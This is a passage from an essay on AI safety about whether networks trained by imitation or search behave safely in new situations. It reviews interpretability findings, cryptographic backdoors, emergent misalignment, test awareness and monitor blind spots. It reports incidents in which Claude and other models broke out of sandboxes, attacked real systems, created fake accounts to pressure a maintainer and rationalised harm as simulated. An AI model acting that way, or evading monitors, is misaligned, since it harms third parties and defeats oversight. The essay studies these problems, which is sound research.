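The answers of two complete networks aren't enough to tell which procedure each used. The networks' confidence in their answers provides a clue, but only to someone who already knows both formulas. Many networks fitted neither procedure. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the networks without circles for later study.

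Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. They analysed whole groups of neurons together and found almost the same disc-shaped arrangement in both. They concluded that the two networks use the same algorithm, and that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for all such networks. Neither side disputes that the networks place the numbers on circles. They disagree mainly about what happens between that step and scoring the answers.

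One difficulty is deciding when two procedures count as the same. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one algorithm can match many arrangements of parts in a network, and one arrangement can match many algorithms. Which procedure the network uses matters little for addition, where anyone can check every sum, but it does matter for a network that imitates people, because nobody can check every message it might receive.

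### How a Claude model adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, produces its answers. Single neurons in such a model often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million features that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced how the features influenced one another and the answer. They then changed some of these features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected. For instance, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step, and the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

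The model adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to select 95, which is 3 away from 92, over 85, which is 7 away.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the correct answer, 95. Its output described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no such procedure inside the model. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If operators ask an imitator why it did something, they may likewise get the reasons a person would give, whatever procedure produced the action.

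Part of the procedure resembles human arithmetic, since many people also memorise the sums of single digits. The model also uses its memorised sums outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation would end. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could calculate the publication year, 1995, from the volume number because the journal began around 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is direct evidence, which a test of plain sums could not provide, that the model uses the same mechanism in very different settings.

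A large network may not use the same method as a small one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on a version of Llama 3.1, the open model from which Binz and colleagues built Centaur. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model used the same base-ten mechanism as for ordinary sums, rather than a separate clock with twelve positions.

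Lindsey and colleagues also found part of the mechanism Claude uses to handle unfamiliar names. When they gave the model the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". That is reasonable for a text predictor, because such a sentence normally ends with a sport. When they asked the question in a chat, the model replied that it had no record of him. In chats, a group of features for being unable to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers turned on the familiarity features while asking about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. So further training had added a check for unfamiliar names to a predictor that would otherwise guess. Nobody has shown that a similar check covers unfamiliar situations in general.

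### Planners inside networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The best-understood example of learned planning is a network that learned this game by reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure built in. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a plan inside the network that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level the network sometimes paces in circles, which gives it more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing the plan changes what the network does.

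*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network makes its plans. The network holds 96 maps of the puzzle, each with a value for every square. In a map for "down", a high value on a square means that the network's plan includes pushing a box down from that square. The network's parameters spread high values from square to square, so paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

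The researchers tested this account by erasing what some of the maps had stored from earlier steps. The rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6 percent when they did this to the 59 maps that hold paths, and by 10.5 percent when they did it to the other 37. When they altered the maps of planned movements to indicate a different move, the network made that move 88 percent of the time. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They could not work out what 21 of the 96 maps do.

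Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers adapt the network to an unfamiliar situation. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and they wanted it to solve a 40 by 40 board, where paths are much longer. They multiplied the parameters that extend paths by 1.4, which made long paths more stable, and the network solved the board without training on larger ones. One large puzzle is a modest test, but understanding a model should make this kind of change possible.

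Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. It searches for plans that serve a goal, and that goal differs slightly from the score used in training. The training score falls by 0.1 for every step, so it favours short solutions. The network instead takes whichever path connects a box to a target first. That is usually the shorter path, but the values inside the network don't measure length, and the researchers used this to get it to take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless. The plans they found concern only boxes on a grid and don't depend on knowledge of training or the world outside the game, which a scheming planner would need.

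Researchers have found look-ahead in chess as well. The chess engine Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that in some positions the network also looks ahead by itself. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several lines of play. How it does this varies a lot between positions. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits the network learned in training can override the results of its look-ahead. Researchers who find a planner in a network therefore still have to show when it determines the network's behavior.

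Both of these networks learned from rewards and not by imitating people. Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned by predicting text, although it has had further training since. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features, or adding one for another word, changed how the line was likely to end. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

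Human poets also choose a rhyme in advance, so this planning may be part of a good imitation. An investigator who found a plan inside a copy of Cohen's household would still have to work out whether the plan was the household's or the network's own. In Sokoban, the researchers knew the rules, the goal and the shape of the board, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a similar list of the goals an imitator might have.

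### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement features reproduce the original network imperfectly, and the leftover errors have no interpretation. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model takes information from one word instead of another. The researchers call their cases existence proofs, and say the sample is biased because they chose to report prompts for which the method worked.

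Each of their explanations also applies to a single prompt. If a copy refused to delete its team, the method might show which features led to that refusal, but a message with different wording could activate others. Taufeeque and colleagues instead derived their account of the Sokoban network from its parameters, which stay the same for every board. An operator needs this kind of account for unfamiliar situations, but researchers have it only for networks much smaller than Claude.

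*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, found much the same gap. Most results from attempts at complete understanding still come from small, controlled settings, and it is unclear whether the methods will transfer to the most advanced models. Automated tools can examine millions of features in those models, but mistakes at one stage carry over to the next, and people may trust the output too readily. The survey rates complete understanding high on resistance to deception by the model, and rates methods that rely on a model's own explanations low. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a harmless example of an explanation that doesn't match what the model computed.

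Developers could instead train networks that are easier to understand. Weight-sparse training, one of several such methods in the survey, sets most of the connections between a network's parts to zero, so each part interacts with only a few others and there is less to trace. Other methods limit how many features can be active at once or how widely attention can spread. All these methods restrict which algorithms training can find. If the best network trained this way predicts people less accurately than an ordinary one, operators have to choose between accuracy and ease of understanding.

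Ayonrinde and Jaburi have also examined whether full understanding is possible in principle. They argue that neural networks contain explanations that people can extract and understand, but that this kind of research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The addition networks fit the conjecture well. A network that imitates people may fit it less well, because it may have to contain much of what makes people complicated, and an accurate explanation of it might be too long for anyone to follow.

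### Flaws that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Here the trigger is a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains such a signature, and then it does what the attacker wants. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do.

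In this construction, someone who inspected the model's parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for certain training methods. The attacker uses the agreed training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the program draws. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can then detect the backdoor, even with full access to the parameters and training data.

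So no efficient inspection method can certify every possible network. If the people in charge of Cohen's copies bought the imitator from a supplier they didn't trust, testing could not rule out a backdoor of this kind. They would need to control the training themselves, including the source of its random numbers.

But a flaw that an adversary designs to be hard to find is little evidence about the flaws that ordinary training produces. A cryptographer can multiply two enormous primes to get a number that nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time, yet two thirds of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, and anyone can find that factor at once. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker likewise builds the difficulty in on purpose. Gradient descent favours changes that improve the predictions, and a signature check that never succeeds during training would not affect them. Ordinary training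 might still produce flaws that are hard to find for other reasons, but this theorem doesn't establish that it does.

An outsider is more likely to be able to plant examples in the training data than to control the whole training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that flaws planted through data do not have this kind of protection. Operators may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and three other researchers published work on this in 2025.

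### When there has to be a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks when a network's behaviour must have an explanation. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason why one digit should be more common, and a large imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

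ARC uses reversible circuits to make the idea precise. These circuits scramble a string of bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit that takes 3n bits has 2²ⁿ inputs whose last n bits are all zero. If the circuit scrambles thoroughly, each of these inputs has about a one in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output whose last n bits are also zero, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. With n = 10, that is about a thousand out of a million. If none of them do, either the circuit's structure prevents it or an event with a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has happened by chance.

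ARC conjectures that an efficient program can check the reason. Every circuit with this property would have a fairly short explanation that the program accepts, while for at least 99 percent of random circuits the program would accept no explanation. ARC hopes that something similar holds for neural networks. If a network never takes a disastrous action over a vast range of inputs, its structure should contain a reason that a computer can check.

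If the conjecture is true, an explanation exists and a computer can check it, but people may still be unable to find it. For example, an attacker who planted Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor could explain it briefly by revealing how it was made, but nobody else could efficiently discover that.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so it wants an algorithm to use the explanation instead of a person. ARC wants to calculate the probability that a random input produces a catastrophic output from the network's structure, because running the network repeatedly misses very rare failures.

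*Low probability estimation* describes the general aim as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that a method based on a network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well. In ARC's earlier experiments, methods that used the network's internals were better than simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Its researchers have since been working on the theory of simpler networks with random parameters, which have no learned structure to explain and are much easier to analyse than trained networks. According to a comment in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters will have a single explanation of about the same size, which an algorithm could use to answer many questions about the network. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls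 the research plan an ambitious bet.

If the bet succeeds, operators could estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any test. But the average still depends on how x is chosen. To estimate how often a copy that manages other copies would delete them, the operators would have to describe the messages it is likely to receive, including those nobody has thought of yet.

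## Language models in use and under test

Operators now let language models work on computers for hours with little supervision, including in situations that nobody planned for. In 2026, several of these models did things that few people in the same job would do. These cases are only indirect evidence about AIs trained to predict human actions, because developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict human text, often with rewards for completing tasks. This later training can take a model far from the behavior it learned from people, so when the finished model departs from human conduct, the cause may be the later training, a poor prediction of people, or both.

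A researcher could separate these causes by putting a base model and its further-trained version into the same situations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower comparison, of a large Claude model before and after one kind of later training. Anthropic trained the model on 80 sets of tasks, all from the company's own training programme, in which a model could cheat and still collect the reward. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Training that rewards cheating can therefore cause such behaviour, but the comparison does not show how a model trained only on text would have acted.

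### How training on one thing spreads

Training often changes a model's behaviour in situations the developers did not have in mind. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned this behaviour on other tasks, whose instructions did mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the tasks.

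In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AIs should enslave people. This did not happen when the training data contained the same code but the requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

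*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a possible explanation for this difference. A model learns to simulate many characters in order to predict text by many different writers. Further training then brings out and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

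Suppose that before the extra training a model assigns 99 percent probability to honest programmers, who leave a security hole in one program in a hundred, and 1 percent to malicious ones, who leave a hole in every second program. After two programs with holes, a malicious programmer is about 25 times as likely as an honest one. If the user had asked for the holes, both kinds of programmer would have supplied them, and the probabilities would not have changed. Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, but it could similarly shift a network toward the malicious programmer in the first case and not in the second.

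If the account is right, a model is more likely to stay human-like in a new situation, because the character it plays still has its own reasons for acting. But the characters in human writing include con artists, villains and the murderous computers of science fiction, so a model that stays in character may still act unlike anyone its developers wanted it to copy. Anthropic is also unsure how complete the account is. Further training might give a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and longer training might make models less like characters.

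Training in good conduct can also generalize. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. However, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

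The idea of selecting a character can fit both results. Thoughtful advice suggests an adviser who cares about the answer, while a right answer to a test case could come from a character who has merely learned the test. But because the idea fits both wide and narrow spread, it is not yet much use to a developer. It would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict, before training on a set of examples, how far the effects will spread.

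### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models accidentally faced an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine as part of a fictional scenario. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

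One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. A third, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

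The research model stopped when it detected that it had left the exercise, as a decent person might. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. The one recorded run, taken alone, would have made the model look far more careful than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately turned on internet access and had turned off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 as 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake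 accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight in its own four incidents, so these models do not look like the schemers that safety researchers worry about most. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed other copies of the model single results from the transcript, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.

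Something earlier in the transcript had evidently changed how the model interpreted new evidence. After writing that the internet was a simulation, the model may have treated its own statement as evidence, like the predictor in the example of the prize and the frog. A bias towards finishing the task would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, a copy of Cohen's household might make the same mistake if it received a strange but true message.

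### Told that the target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK incident from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They removed wording that described real people as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the outside world's responses. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue.

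With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers had removed the talk of personas, so the model's own earlier wording can't fully explain its behavior. The model could draw the right conclusion from the facts when asked, but a direct prohibition changed its behavior far more than the facts had.

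In Anthropic's replays of the software library incident, hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the similar name, was more responsive, proceeding much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

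Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models, all of them Claude. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked.

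The models' answers about the maintainer often contained bad arguments. Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes also cited the date, 2026, as a reason, although that was the actual date. The researchers found 14 or 15 clearly invalid kinds of argument, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably also have produced some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

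Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic's records only partly support this. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 percent late in it, so at least these mild forms did not become more common during that stage. The model may have learned biased reasoning in earlier training, including from the many excuses in human writing. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

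To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a tempting route through an uninvolved third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
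| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

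GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly wrote that its results were fabricated.

### Whether people show the same gap

People also do things that they would condemn if asked. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts. Students who had only read a description of the experiment expected about 1 percent of people to go that far. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) re-examined Milgram's records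 and found that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were painful were less likely to obey.

So a model that condemns an act and then commits it, using a convenient doubt about whether the victim is suffering as an excuse, may be behaving much like a human. A model trained on human writing could have learned this from people. Anthropic saw a milder case in a simulated business, where Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to take part in it.

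The comparison with Milgram's volunteers is loose, though. An experimenter in the room urged them to continue, and many of them protested or showed great distress. Mythos 5 had only an unfinished exercise to prompt it to continue. The students who predicted the outcome were also different people from the volunteers, whereas the UK researchers questioned the same model at the same point in its work.

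A closer test would give professional security testers the same exercise, which has no legitimate solution, and put the same clarifications in their notes. The testers would believe that the fictional maintainer was real. Researchers could then compare how many testers attacked with how many called the attack harmful when asked. Most testers would presumably stop well before the sixteenth clarification, if only because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. If so, Mythos 5 failed the looser standard of avoiding the disasters a person would avoid, even though its excuses were recognisably human.

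### What a clean record rules out

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. More testing might have helped, but a model that fails at a rate p still has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all of n independent trials. For 10,000 trials, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so 10,000 clean trials can't rule out lower rates with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures in a million uses. In general, n clean trials rule out only rates above about 3/n, so it takes about three million to rule out rates above one in a million.

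Trials are often less independent than this assumes. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which would put its rate of attempted attacks below about 1 percent if the runs were independent. But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, each repeated three times. If a model always attacks in certain scenarios and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information, and the results show only that the model attacks in fewer than about 3 percent of such scenarios.

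The calculation also applies only to situations like those tested. Anthropic discovered its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which a model might have reached the internet. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have missed all six runs about 64 percent of the time, and a tester might have concluded that such behaviour was very rare. It was common under certain conditions, occurring in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the UK exercise. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its rules, and more trials of the usual exercises would not have filled that gap.

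Operators can also watch a model in use and try to catch what the tests missed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the work afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the library incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

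### Models that suspect a test

A test is itself an unusual situation, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave differently from how it would in use. It may behave better because it infers that its conduct is being tested, and the test will then make it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse if it infers that its victims are imaginary, in which case the test may make it look more dangerous than it is.

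Both suspicions appeared in the 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests. Attacks on simulated victims still matter as evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model's reasoning treated its surroundings as simulated in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

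A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make most of a test uninformative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it considers this. Only about 400 of 10,000 trials would then show how it behaves otherwise, and even if it never failed in those trials, its failure rate could still be 0.75 percent, or 7,500 failures in a million uses. The assumption is pessimistic, since a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation and then act as it would have anyway.

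A schemer would be even harder to catch. UK AISI, which tests models for sabotage of safety research, notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage the work only when confident of success, and that its current methods might miss this. More realistic tests help with a model that looks for signs of artificiality, but they help less with one that waits for an opportunity no tester could safely provide.

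Developers still have to decide whether to use their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in all contexts and has gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

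In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as the models become more capable, even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

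## Does the worry apply to every safety proposal?

If today's models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, developers will need another reason to trust stronger ones. Dai's objection in *Just Imitate Humans?* could rule out every such reason. Cohen agreed that nobody should trust an "algorithm soup", but pointed out that if messy searches will always beat careful design, and nobody can expect a messy search to make anything safe, work on AI safety looks hopeless. Cohen asked whether this was "a general argument against every AI Safety proposal". Dai said it was one reason to be pessimistic about AI safety in general, but hoped that imitating humans might be an exception and was open to the argument being wrong.

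Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Capable AI will come from a messy search.
2. Nobody can trust the product of a messy search in new situations.
3. Every safety proposal depends on such a product behaving well in new situations.

If all three are true, nobody can trust any safety proposal in new situations. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Designs with formal guarantees

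Cohen sent Dai a more deliberate way to produce a predictor, but in a private message, so other people can't judge it. Two public proposals, guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI, aim to support safety claims with mathematics instead of tests alone, but both still include parts that come from a messy search.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, which applies if the world model is right. The AI itself can be an opaque network, as long as the verifier can establish the required properties of the network or its outputs.

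Suppose such a network controls the heating in a room. Nobody understands how it works, but someone proves that from any starting temperature within 20 degrees of the target, the gap shrinks by at least 10 percent every minute. After 50 minutes the room must be within about 0.1 degrees of the target, even if it started at a temperature nobody had tested. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the room, and that model may be wrong if someone opens a window.

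The worry about new situations therefore applies to the world model instead of the network. Engineers can write a world model by hand for some aircraft controllers. For environments that include an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a computer may have to learn the model, and they warn that many learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks just above having no world model. The higher-ranked options include, in ascending order, learned causal models that people can test against scientific ones, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics.

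People are especially hard to include in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest that the world model could instead allow each person a set of possible behaviours, with the verifier proving safety for all of them. For example, a car's designers might prove that it will stop in time for any pedestrian who moves at up to three metres a second, without predicting where a particular pedestrian will go. The guarantee becomes harder to obtain as the set gets wider, and if pedestrians could move at any speed, the designers could prove safety only for a parked car.

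An imperfect world model can still support a guarantee if its makers know how imperfect it is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification within the model for n steps, then the AI meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, this is about 90 percent. But in an unfamiliar situation, ε may be unknown.

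Some people object that the world is too complex for any world model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection would apply to every safety strategy, since they all depend on assumptions about the world and a world model only makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument doesn't quite answer the objection, because the AI's accurate model could be hidden in its parameters, leaving people without a version they can read.

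The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on this approach since 2024. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled its plans to develop specialised AI systems for the purpose because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, also thought it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper" (*Safeguarded AI*). ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools that would help large numbers of AI agents produce formal proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified software already has a good record. The core of one verified operating system withstood sustained attacks by testers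 on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Even these tools depend on learned components. Ammann expects to use neural certificates as well as AI agents that write software and proofs. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees some property. For example, a measure of energy that falls at every step guarantees that a system will settle down. A neural network may need a long, messy search to find a certificate, but a small, trusted program can check it without relying on how it was found.

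This is a counterexample to the premise that nobody can trust the product of a messy search. But the check requires a precise specification, and a firewall is much easier to specify than a good copy of Cohen's household. Nobody can write down what the household would do in every situation, which is why an imitator has to be trained.

### Changing what the search aims at

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes to keep the search but change its objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that would help with research and could also serve as a guardrail on other AIs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI. Cohen is a co-author, although the predictor is designed to avoid imitating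 people. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models trained to imitate people inherit human drives such as self-preservation.

Before training, a program would label most text as a statement someone made, for example that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat. It would label only proofs, measurements and similar records as facts. To explain why the person wrote this statement, the predictor would also have to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. Operators could then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it would have no direct incentive to influence people.

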